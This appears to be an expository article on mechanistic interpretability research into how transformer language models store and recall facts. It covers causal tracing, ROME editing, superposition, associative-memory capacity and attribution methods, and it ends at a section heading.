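# Distributed, redundant and self-repairing storage of knowledge in transformers

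## What it means for a transformer to store a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Almost all such models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of similar layers. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, and these come to hold many facts. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", even a fairly small model continues with "Italy", which does not appear in the prompt.

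No programmer put a transformer's facts into its weights, and there is no index for looking them up. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the computations inside trained networks, have had to search for them by experiment. Experiments in 2022 suggested that a fact is stored in a fairly small region of the network. Later work found that recalling a fact often takes many layers, that the network often has a second way to reach the same answer, and that when an experimenter disables one part, other parts can make up some of the loss. These findings matter to anyone who hopes to correct or delete a fact by changing a few weights.

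The literature treats a fact as having three parts: a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (is in the country of) and an attribute (Italy), which many papers call the object.

### One prompt through the network

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used the Colosseum prompt to study recall, and it is short enough to follow all the way through. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Names often fall into several: "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" in an example from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The model looks up a vector for each token, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication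 channel. It does no processing itself; each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. At layer $\ell$ and position $i$,

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). A component is any part that adds to the stream in this way: a head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron inside one.

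Attention heads carry information between positions. A head at the last token, "of", takes a weighted mix of the residual streams at all the tokens so far, passes it through the head's matrices and adds the result to the stream at "of". An MLP works on one position at a time. Its first matrix maps the stream onto a larger set of neurons, a nonlinear function suppresses some of them, and a second matrix maps the rest back to the stream. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives a simple picture of how that second matrix can hold a fact. If some direction is active whenever the text is about Michael Jordan, the weights leading out of it can add a vector for "basketball" to the stream. The association is stored in the weights as a disposition, whether or not the model is running, while the added vector exists only during a run.

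Each position can use information only from its own token and the tokens before it. If "country of" comes after "Colosseum" in the prompt, those words cannot influence any facts the model retrieves at "Colosseum".

At the last position the model divides the residual stream by $\sigma$, a measure of the stream's overall size. This is the final normalization. An unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out what follows from the stream being a sum. Leaving aside constant terms, the logit is a sum too:

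$$\text{logit}(\text{Italy}) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{c} c \cdot w_{\text{Italy}}$$

Here $c$ runs over the starting vector and the output of every component at the last position, and $w_{\text{Italy}}$ is the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to "Italy". Each component has its own term, and the terms are linked only through $\sigma$, which depends on all of them.

### Removing and replacing components

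To learn what a component does, researchers use ablation, which means they replace its output during a run and see how the model's answer changes. Ablation has three common forms. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with the component's output on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning in the rest of the network. Values from a real prompt also tend to keep the network closer to its ordinary states.

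Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda explain activation patching with a shorter Colosseum prompt. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the saved output. The experimenter measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for every layer. The other prompt determines what the experiment tests. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would find the components that handle the language of the text, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would find those that select which attribute to give.

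The direction of copying also determines what the experiment tests. Copying values from an altered prompt into an intact run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary for the answer. Copying intact values into an altered run (denoising) tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer.

The size of a component's contribution can also mean either its direct effect or its total effect. For example, an attention head might add 0.5 to the logit of "Italy" (the numbers here are from Rushing and Nanda (2024), *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*). If we replace the head's output with one that adds nothing to "Italy", and hold every other component and $\sigma$ at their original values, the logit falls by 0.5. This is the head's direct effect. If we instead let everything after the head recompute, the logit might fall by only 0.2, which is the total effect. Changes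 in later components and in $\sigma$ have made up the other 0.3, and this is the self-repair. Part of it can come from normalization alone, because removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, which lowers $\sigma$ and gives every remaining term more weight.

A fall of 0.9 would mean that later components did worse without the head's output. The measure is net, so 0.4 of repair combined with 0.1 of new damage would also give 0.3.

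### The account of 2022 and 2023

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of denoising called causal tracing, which uses three runs of the model. In the first, the experimenters run the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its internal values. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model usually no longer gives the right answer. In the third, they repeat the noisy run but restore one internal value from the first, to measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

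Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at one point, the subject's last token at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a subject and output remembered properties of it, that these outputs accumulate, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well.

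The results support a narrower interpretation than the one they became known for. Causal tracing tests whether restoring a state is sufficient to recover the model's prediction. The residual stream at layer 15 already contains everything the lower layers have added, so restoring it also restores what those layers added. Even so, restoring it recovered less than half of what was lost.

As a second test, the same team built ROME, an editing method that changes one matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a new attribute for the subject. They evaluated it on CounterFact, a dataset they compiled of 21,919 records, each pairing a true fact with a false target. A record typically includes two paraphrases, to check that the edit survives rewording, and ten prompts about similar subjects that share the true attribute and should keep it. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more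 probable than the true one on nearly every edited statement and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On the prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. CounterFact has since become the usual source of prompts for studies of recall. As a result, much of the evidence concerns single-sentence facts with very short answers.

Geva and colleagues asked how the fact gets from the subject to the answer. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and described three steps:

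1. *Subject enrichment.* At the subject's last token, early MLP layers add many attributes at once. Translated into vocabulary, the residual stream for "Iron Man" yields "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Zeroing early MLP outputs there, ten layers at a time, cut the share of subject-related words among the top 50 by about 88%. Zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.
2. *Relation propagation.* Information from the relation's words moves to the last token. When the experimenters blocked attention from the last token to the words outside the subject, the answer's probability fell by 35 to 45%.
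3. *Attribute extraction.* In later layers, attention heads at the last token draw the requested attribute out of the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in those layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%.

In this account, the MLP layers build up information about the Colosseum, and attention heads then extract "Italy" because the prompt requires a country. The account also places some storage in the attention heads. In about 30% of the cases where attention extracted the attribute in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own matrices mapped the subject to the attribute. These mappings were spread over 150 heads.

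The early-MLP pattern also does not hold in every family of models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on models from several developers. GPT and LLaMA models matched the pattern, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. The main comparison used small models and 100 facts, so it gives stronger evidence that the pattern varies than it does for why.

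### Distributed, redundant and self-repairing

People who doubt that a fact has one location often conflate three claims. A fact is *distributed* if recalling it requires contributions from many components. It is *redundant* if two or more sets of components can each produce it alone. *Self-repair* occurs when changes in later components or in normalization make up for part of the direct effect lost to an ablation.

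Each of these properties can hold without the others, as four invented networks show. In all four, "Spain" always has a logit of 2.5, so the network answers "Italy" only when Italy's logit is higher.

| Network | Contributions to "Italy" | Intact logit | Logit after removing A | Answer then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed only | A, B and C add 1 each | 3 | 2 | Spain |
| Redundant only | A and B add 3 each | 6 | 3 | Italy |
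| Self-repairing only | A adds 4; B adds 0, or 2 if A is gone | 4 | 2 | Spain |
| Distributed and redundant | A, B and C add 1.5 each | 4.5 | 3 | Italy |

In the self-repairing network, B makes up for half of what A contributed, but the answer is still lost because B alone is not enough. In the redundant network, the answer survives even though no component changes its behaviour. The last network needs any two of its components to produce the answer.

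Removing A gives the same logit and the same answer in the first and third networks. The second and fourth networks also match each other. To tell the matching networks apart, an experimenter also has to remove B, remove components in pairs, and record what the remaining components do after each removal.

Real components may not simply add up as they do in the table. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort connections into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs every input, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER sums its inputs, as in the table. Noising one input of an OR gate changes nothing because the other still carries the answer, and denoising one input of an AND gate changes nothing because the other is still noised. A null result from patching is therefore weak evidence that the patched site lacks the information. *PatchLens*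 (2026), an adaptation of these methods for non-experts, gives the usual rule that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. But when a fact is stored redundantly, the information may also be at the patched site.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) attributes the difficulty to these experiments' assumption that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. When two causes are each enough to produce the effect, neither passes that test. Patching several components at once can help, but the number of combinations grows very quickly.

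### Storing a fact and processing it

An ablation that destroys an answer shows that recall needs the component, but not that the component stores the fact. For example, a head that carries "Italy" from the subject to the last token may also carry the countries of the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal, without storing any of these facts. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) allow for this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. By their definition, a necessary layer may extract part of the attribute from the weights, prepare the subject's representation so that a later layer can extract the attribute, or convert an extracted value into a form from which the model can decode the answer. Only a layer that does the first of these stores part of the fact. Their definition therefore doesn't strictly allow them to infer, as they do, that knowledge is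 stored across many layers because recall needs many layers.

Storage and computation are not always easy to distinguish. Beckmann notes that one can read any matrix multiplication either as combining its inputs or as retrieving stored rows, and that the two readings are mathematically equivalent. In practice, one can test whether damage to the model affects only a specific fact. Damage that makes the model lose the Colosseum's location in Italy but not the locations of other landmarks is better evidence of storage than damage that makes it lose them all.

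The distinctions matter most when someone changes the weights. *Knowledge editing* means changing weights so that a model gives a new answer for a chosen fact. *Unlearning* means changing weights so that a model no longer holds or gives chosen knowledge. Editing methods have relied on the localization results. For example, ROME's default target in GPT-J, layer 6, comes from averaged causal tracing, as noted in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

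But an edit can succeed without changing the original fact. In the redundant network above, adding 4 to the logit of "Spain" raises it to 6.5, above the 6 for "Italy", and leaves A and B as they were. A differently worded prompt that does not trigger the change could still produce "Italy". Unlearning is harder because it must disable every set of components sufficient to produce the answer. If a fact is distributed, breaking one necessary component stops the answer but leaves the rest of the stored information in the weights. Self-repair happens within a single run, without retraining, so it can offset part of a deletion as soon as the altered model is used. It also makes ablation understate a component's importance in the intact network, which can mislead people choosing what to change.

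## Theory: how many facts can share the same weights

A network can store far more facts than it has neurons if each fact is a pattern over many weights and each weight serves many facts. If each fact had its own neuron, the network could store no more facts than it had neurons, and deleting a fact would only require finding its neuron. Sharing weights causes interference, which means that recalling one fact also brings up traces of others. The math is simplest for a single MLP layer.

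### An MLP layer as a memory

One can think of the neuron activations inside an MLP layer as a key, $k$, which the layer's second matrix, $W$, maps to a value, $v$. Geva and others proposed in 2021 that each neuron is a separate memory slot, and that its column of $W$ holds what the layer adds when the neuron is active. Meng and colleagues contrast this view with their own, which treats $W$ as a linear associative memory, a model from the 1970s in which the whole pattern of activations is the key.

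The simplest associative memory adds up one matrix for each stored pair:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i k_i^{\top}$ is as large as $W$ itself, so storing one fact changes nearly every weight a little. If the keys have length 1, looking up the first one gives

$$W k_1 = v_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} (k_j \cdot k_1)\, v_j$$

The first term is the right value and the rest is interference. Each other fact interferes in proportion to the overlap between its key and the key being looked up. Perpendicular keys don't interfere, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of them.

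Here is an invented memory that holds three facts with two-dimensional keys. The Colosseum has the key $(1, 0)$, the Eiffel Tower $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the Taj Mahal $(-0.5, 0.87)$. The Eiffel Tower's key overlaps each of the others by 0.5, and those two overlap each other by −0.5. For simplicity, each country has its own output direction, so all the interference comes from the keys. The last column shows the effect of an edit explained below.

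| Subject | Scores for Italy, France, India | Scores after moving the Colosseum to India |
|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | **1**, 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, **1** |
| Eiffel Tower | 0.5, **1**, 0.5 | 0, 0.75, **1.25** |
| Taj Mahal | −0.5, 0.5, **1** | 0, **0.75**, 0.25 |

Before the edit, every subject gives some score to wrong countries, but the right country always scores highest. The memory returns the country with the highest score, so it recalls all three facts correctly.

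### Rewriting one pair

ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, changes such a memory so that a chosen key $k_*$ returns a new value $v_*$. Let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the difference between the wanted output and the current one. The edit has to add a matrix $\Delta$ for which $\Delta k_* = r$. Many matrices would do, so ROME uses the one that least disturbs the outputs for the keys already stored, which means minimizing $\sum_i |\Delta k_i|^2$. (Meng and colleagues pose the problem as refitting all the stored pairs by least squares. This comes to the same thing if $W$ was the best fit to begin with.)

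Let $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}$, a matrix that summarizes how the stored keys are spread. Minimizing with a Lagrange multiplier for each output dimension gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and therefore $\Delta = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. The requirement that $\Delta k_* = r$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

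The added part is rank-one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. Any other key $k_j$ now returns its old output plus $r$ multiplied by $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_j \,/\, k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$.

In the example, $C$ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so each share is the overlap with the Colosseum's key: 0.5 for the Eiffel Tower and −0.5 for the Taj Mahal. To make the Colosseum return India alone, $r$ must be $(-1, -0.5, 1.5)$. Adding half of this to the Eiffel Tower's scores and subtracting half from the Taj Mahal's gives the last column of the table. The edit makes the Colosseum return India, but it also changes the Eiffel Tower's answer to India and the Taj Mahal's to France.

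No edit that moved the Colosseum to India could have avoided all the damage. The Eiffel Tower's key is the sum of the other two keys, so its scores are always the sum of theirs. If India scores higher than France for both the Colosseum and the Taj Mahal, it must also score higher for the Eiffel Tower. Moving the Colosseum to France would have been safer, because the other two landmarks would have kept the right answers even though their scores shifted.

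In a real model, ROME estimates these quantities. It takes $k_*$ as the average key over 50 short texts that end with the subject's name, and it estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text. It finds $v_*$ by searching for an output that leads the whole network to predict the new attribute, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". The search depends only on the network's predictions, so an edit can succeed and still leave the original fact in place.

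### Superposition

The same crowding can occur in the activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being about Michael Jordan. When all the features were usually present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

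In what Elhage and colleagues call superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of interference. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so a high-dimensional space has room for many features that overlap only slightly.

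Facts about named things suit this kind of storage because each comes up rarely. Very little text is about the Colosseum, for example. If there are more features than neurons, the features can't have one neuron each, so a feature's direction spans many neurons and each neuron is used for many features. Silencing one neuron would weaken many facts slightly and probably remove none. Elhage and colleagues find that neurons with a single clear meaning are rare in large language models, as superposition would lead one to expect. But their demonstrations use tiny networks with artificial data, and they say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

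### Can an edit be both exact and local?

The damage in the three-landmark example is a case of a more general limit. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that once a matrix stores more facts than it has dimensions, no edit can have both perfect generalization and perfect locality. Perfect generalization here means only that the edited key returns exactly its new value, and perfect locality means that all the other stored keys return exactly what they did before. The proof does not cover the consequences of the new fact or paraphrases that produce a different key.

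The basic claim is correct under these definitions. When there are more than $d$ keys in $d$ dimensions, a key is normally a weighted sum of the others, like the Eiffel Tower's key above. Any edit to the linear map that keeps the outputs for the other keys the same must therefore keep the output for this key the same too.

For $n$ evenly spread keys of equal length, the rank-one formula implies that the squared disturbances to the other facts add up to at least $n/d - 1$ times the squared size of $r$. In the example, the sum is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. For Llama-2 7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, Guo takes $d$ as 4,096 and $n/d$ as about 2.1. The disturbance is spread over about 8,600 keys, and a typical one moves by about 1% of the size of the edit. An edit can't be perfectly local, but a shift that small usually won't change the answer of a model that picks its highest-scoring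 token.

Guo also derives a limit of about 13 edits for the same model, after which the accumulated disturbance exceeds a set tolerance. This result is much less convincing, because the proof assumes only a maximum size for the overlaps between keys, which can't establish a minimum amount of interference. The calculation also adds up the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way. If they are independent, as the proof assumes elsewhere, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, and the same figures give a limit of about 85.

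In Guo's own trials, retention of other facts did fall below 90% between 10 and 15 ROME edits. This agreement only weakly supports the theory, because Guo calibrated the tolerance on the same kind of damage, and other tolerances in the range considered give budgets from 6 to 19. The theory also describes only one linear matrix, so it doesn't cover what other layers store about the same fact.

### Capacity

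Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how many pairs one matrix can store. They assume that the keys and values point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, and they count a recall as correct if the right answer scores highest. With high probability, the simple sum $W$ can then store $N$ pairs if $d^2$ exceeds $N$ by a factor of some power of $\log N$. The number of facts can therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, $d^2$, whereas perpendicular keys would limit it to $d$.

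The theorem requires every subject to have a different answer. This is a real restriction, since many landmarks, for example, are in Italy. Without that condition, the capacity of a linear memory can drop to about $d$, and the failed move to India shows how shared answers cause problems. A full MLP does better because its nonlinear function can separate overlapping keys.

Two papers sharpen the linear result. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) puts the largest number of pairs, $p$, that any choice of weights can store at $p \log p = d^2/2$, which is about 630,000 pairs for $d = 4{,}096$ with natural logarithms. The derivation covers a simplified version of the problem that appears to be as hard as the original. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) reports having conjectured the same threshold independently.

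Nichani and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer that must pick out a subject and a relation from irrelevant tokens and give the right attribute. They proved that it can answer every question if either its attention weights or its MLP weights outnumber the facts, again up to logarithmic factors and under some conditions on the model's shape. When they trained such models, they could trade MLP weights for attention weights and keep accuracy near 100%. Capacity alone is therefore no reason to expect transformers to store facts only in their MLPs.

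For deeper models, the evidence comes from training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million weights on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Each biography gave randomly chosen details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They used each model's remaining uncertainty about these details to calculate how many bits of information it must have stored. The best models stored about 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference, and even models with no MLP layers came close to 2.

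This figure holds under favourable conditions:

- **Repetition.** The models met each fact 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures the peak was about 1 bit per weight, and removing the MLPs then cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.
- **Clean data.** When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, and by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000.
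- **Precision.** Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits cost almost nothing, but rounding them to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight by Morris and others, who separated memorization from generalization. Estimates of how much real knowledge a model can hold vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a sufficiently trained model with 7 billion weights could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Lu and others (2024), also cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimate that memorizing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes over the data.

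At 2 bits per weight, a fact takes up very little of a model's capacity. A birth city chosen from 200 takes 7.6 bits, or about four weights. But adding it to an associative memory as $vk^{\top}$ changes nearly every entry of a matrix that may have millions. Each weight must then help store a very large number of facts, so nobody should expect to delete one fact by finding "its" weights. Allen-Zhu and Li infer from the 8-bit result that models store knowledge very compactly across all layers. The compactness follows from their numbers, but they measured a total for the whole model, which doesn't show how many layers any one fact occupies.

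### Many short paths

The capacity results treat a network's weights as one pool, but a transformer divides them among layers, each of which adds to the same residual stream. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, pointed out an effect of this design. Take a network of three blocks, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, each of which adds its output to its input, $y_0$. Written out in full, the network's output is

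$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$$

Information can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with three blocks has $2^3 = 8$ routes from input to output, and one with $n$ blocks has $2^n$. Deleting one block leaves half of the routes open. An older design without skip connections has only one route, and deleting any layer breaks it.

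Veit and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from a 54-block residual network usually made no noticeable difference, and the error rose smoothly as they deleted more. They concluded that residual networks behave like ensembles, groups of models whose outputs are combined. They also found that most of the learning signal travels along fairly short paths during training.

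The comparison is not exact, as Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, note, because the paths share weights and real ensembles don't. They expand a stack of blocks $F_1, \dots, F_n$, each scaled by a factor $\lambda$, as a series:

$$R(z) = z + \lambda \sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F'_j(z)\,F_i(z) + \dots$$

The first sum contains what each block would add if it saw only the original input $z$. The second contains each later block's response to what an earlier one added. Removing a block removes its term in the first sum and all the responses to it. The network then loses less than the block contributed if those responses opposed its contribution, which is self-repair, and more if they reinforced it.

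Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found signs of ensemble behaviour in language models. Using about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of models, they separated the effect of depth on loss (prediction error) from the effects of width and training data. The part of the loss due to depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Averaging would produce this pattern. If many layers approximate the same transformation with independent errors, the error of their average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, and the loss depends on the square of that error.

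The layers are not all interchangeable. Liu and colleagues repeated causal tracing with the Space Needle prompt on a model with 12 billion weights and found two separate groups of layers, which correspond to subject enrichment and attribute extraction. They suggest that averaging happens within each group. Their evidence for factual recall comes from a single prompt, and they acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same scaling.

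### Spare room and second copies

Superposition saves space by letting facts share weights, whereas keeping a second copy of a fact takes up space. In a model at its capacity limit, storing every fact twice would halve the number of different facts it could hold.

A single matrix that holds fewer facts than its limit can store them redundantly without keeping separate copies. Nichani and colleagues show that their memory still recalls all $N$ pairs when they pass the keys through only $m$ random directions, provided $md$ exceeds $N$ by enough. Many different parts of a memory with plenty of spare capacity are therefore each sufficient for recall. But this result applies to random keys and a constructed matrix. A trained model might use its spare capacity for backups, rarer facts, or something other than facts.

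Counting the paths through a network also doesn't show whether it stores a fact redundantly. Half the paths skip any given block, but if only that block links the Colosseum to Italy, none of those paths can be used to recall that fact.

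## Attribution studies: several mechanisms add up to one answer

Many components could in theory share the work of recalling a fact, and attribution studies examine how a trained model divides that work in practice. The logit of "Italy" is a sum with one term for each component, so researchers can run the model once and compute how much each component contributes. They don't have to remove any components, so self-repair can't distort the result.

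### Direct logit attribution

The standard method, direct logit attribution, measures a component's direct effect in four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and save the component's output at the last position and the normalization factor $\sigma$.
2. Divide the output by $\sigma$.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix. This gives the component's contribution to the logit of every token in the vocabulary.
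4. Subtract the average contribution across the vocabulary. Raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences from the average matter.

An older technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer to see which tokens have the highest logits there.

Chughtai and colleagues extended direct logit attribution by splitting up the contribution of each attention head. A head's output at the last position is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its contribution to "Italy" is also a sum:

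$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k A_k \,(W_{OV}\,x_k)\cdot w_{\text{Italy}}$$

Here $A_k$ is the head's attention to token $k$, $x_k$ is the normalized residual stream at that token, and $W_{OV}$ is the product of the two matrices that determine what the head copies and where in the stream it writes the result. Separately adding up the terms for "The Colosseum" and for "is in the country of" shows how much the head draws from the subject and how much from the relation.

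In Pythia-2.8B, their main model, head 22 in layer 23 adds 1.257 to the logit of "Italy" on the Colosseum prompt. The subject's tokens contribute 0.960 of this and the relation's tokens contribute 0.304. The remaining −0.007 presumably comes from the word "Fact:", which they put at the start of every prompt.

The split is by position, and a position can hold information about earlier words. By layer 23, the residual stream at "country" may already contain information about the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to the subject from every relation token except the last. "Italy" then fell from first to sixteenth among the tokens that this head promoted from the relation's positions, but the correct country stayed first for the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal.

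### Four mechanisms in one model

Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of". They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits, and it was usually first. They also compiled two lists of wrong answers for each prompt. For the Colosseum, one list contains other attributes of the subject, such as "Rome" and "ruins", and the other contains other countries. They found four mechanisms, all of which write to the last position:

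- **Subject heads** draw mainly on the subject and promote its attributes, including some that the prompt doesn't ask for.
- **Relation heads** draw mainly on the relation and promote many possible answers to it, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one.
- **Mixed heads** draw on both.
- **MLP layers** at the last token promote many possible answers to the relation, much as relation heads do.

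For each relation, Chughtai and colleagues compare how much a head contributes to the right answer from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens, averaged over the prompts with that relation. A head is a subject head if the contribution from the subject's tokens is more than 10 times the contribution from the relation's tokens, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

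Subject heads are also active when the prompt is about a different attribute. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still substantially raises the logit of "basketball". When Chughtai and colleagues applied the matrices of another sports head to the model's representation of the Colosseum, the top result was "fight".

This differs from the account of Geva and colleagues, in which the relation reaches the last token first and then determines which attribute the heads extract. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject changed with the relation in an interpretable way, and all of these dealt with countries. In most cases the model seems to boost both the subject's attributes and the relation's possible answers, and the right answer wins because its two boosts add up. This fits the model's ranking for the Colosseum prompt, which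 puts "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

### What makes a mechanism additive

Chughtai and colleagues call a model's method additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several components each contribute positively and independently to the logit of the right answer.
2. The components are qualitatively different, meaning that they promote different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions reinforce each other on the right answer, even if that answer isn't the top choice of each component alone.

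They illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. The model could memorize the multiples of 6, which would not be additive. Alternatively, one circuit could add 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another could add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant could subtract 1.5. The number 12 then scores 0.5, while 4 and 9 each score −0.5, so only multiples of 6 get a positive score. The second condition rules out a model that just adds the same evidence twice.

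Here is the same idea with invented numbers for the Colosseum. No mechanism ranks "Italy" first, but the sum does.

| Mechanism | Italy | Rome | Albania | Answer if this mechanism is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | **3** | 0 | Albania |
| Relation heads | 1 | 0 | **2** | Rome |
| Mixed heads | 2 | **2.5** | 0.5 | Albania |
| MLPs | 1 | 0 | **3** | Rome |
| Sum | **6** | 5.5 | 5.5 | |

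Additivity and redundancy are easy to confuse because both involve several components that support the same answer. The fact in this example is distributed but not redundant, since removing any one mechanism loses the answer. But an additive fact can also be redundant. If the four scores for "Italy" were 2.9, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.9, "Italy" would still come second in every row, but any three of the mechanisms would put it first.

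Real heads are less uniform than those in the table. Head 22 in layer 23 ranks "Italy" first on its own, but only 0.08 above "Italian". Attribution alone can't show whether the model would still answer correctly without the other heads, or whether other layers could take over.

### How much each mechanism contributes

Across the dataset, Chughtai and colleagues attribute 18% of the right answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLPs. They left out several components that lower the logit, so the percentages are shares of the support for the answer, not of the net logit.

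They also cut each mechanism's direct path to the logits while leaving its influence on later components intact, so the cut could not trigger self-repair. For the country prompts, the model's average loss of 0.51 corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% for the right country, assuming the usual natural logarithms. Cutting the direct path lowers this probability to about 21% for the MLPs, 17% for the subject heads, 9% for the mixed heads and 2% for the relation heads. There were only seven country prompts, and other relations gave different patterns. Removing the subject heads raised the loss by just 17% on sports prompts, and removing the relation heads raised it by 11% on prompts about the main nutrient in a food. The paper's conclusion that losing any mechanism does significant harm is too strong for these two cases.

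The evidence that recall is additive also has more general limits. The filter admits prompts where the right answer ranked as low as tenth, and in those cases the contributions did not add up to a correct answer. Most answers in the dataset are common and clear-cut, such as countries and sports, which this method detects most easily. More importantly, direct effects describe only the last step of recall. The early MLP layers that enrich the subject get almost no credit if they act through later heads, even though those heads would have nothing to extract without them.

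Direct attribution can also miss a component that writes straight to the last position. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found an example in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They used 225 prompts about capitals, combining 15 countries with 15 templates. Decoding the output of one late MLP layer alone gave both the country and its capital a probability of zero. Yet when the model added this output to the residual stream, the capital overtook the country for the first time.

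### A related account: pass on the subject, then convert it

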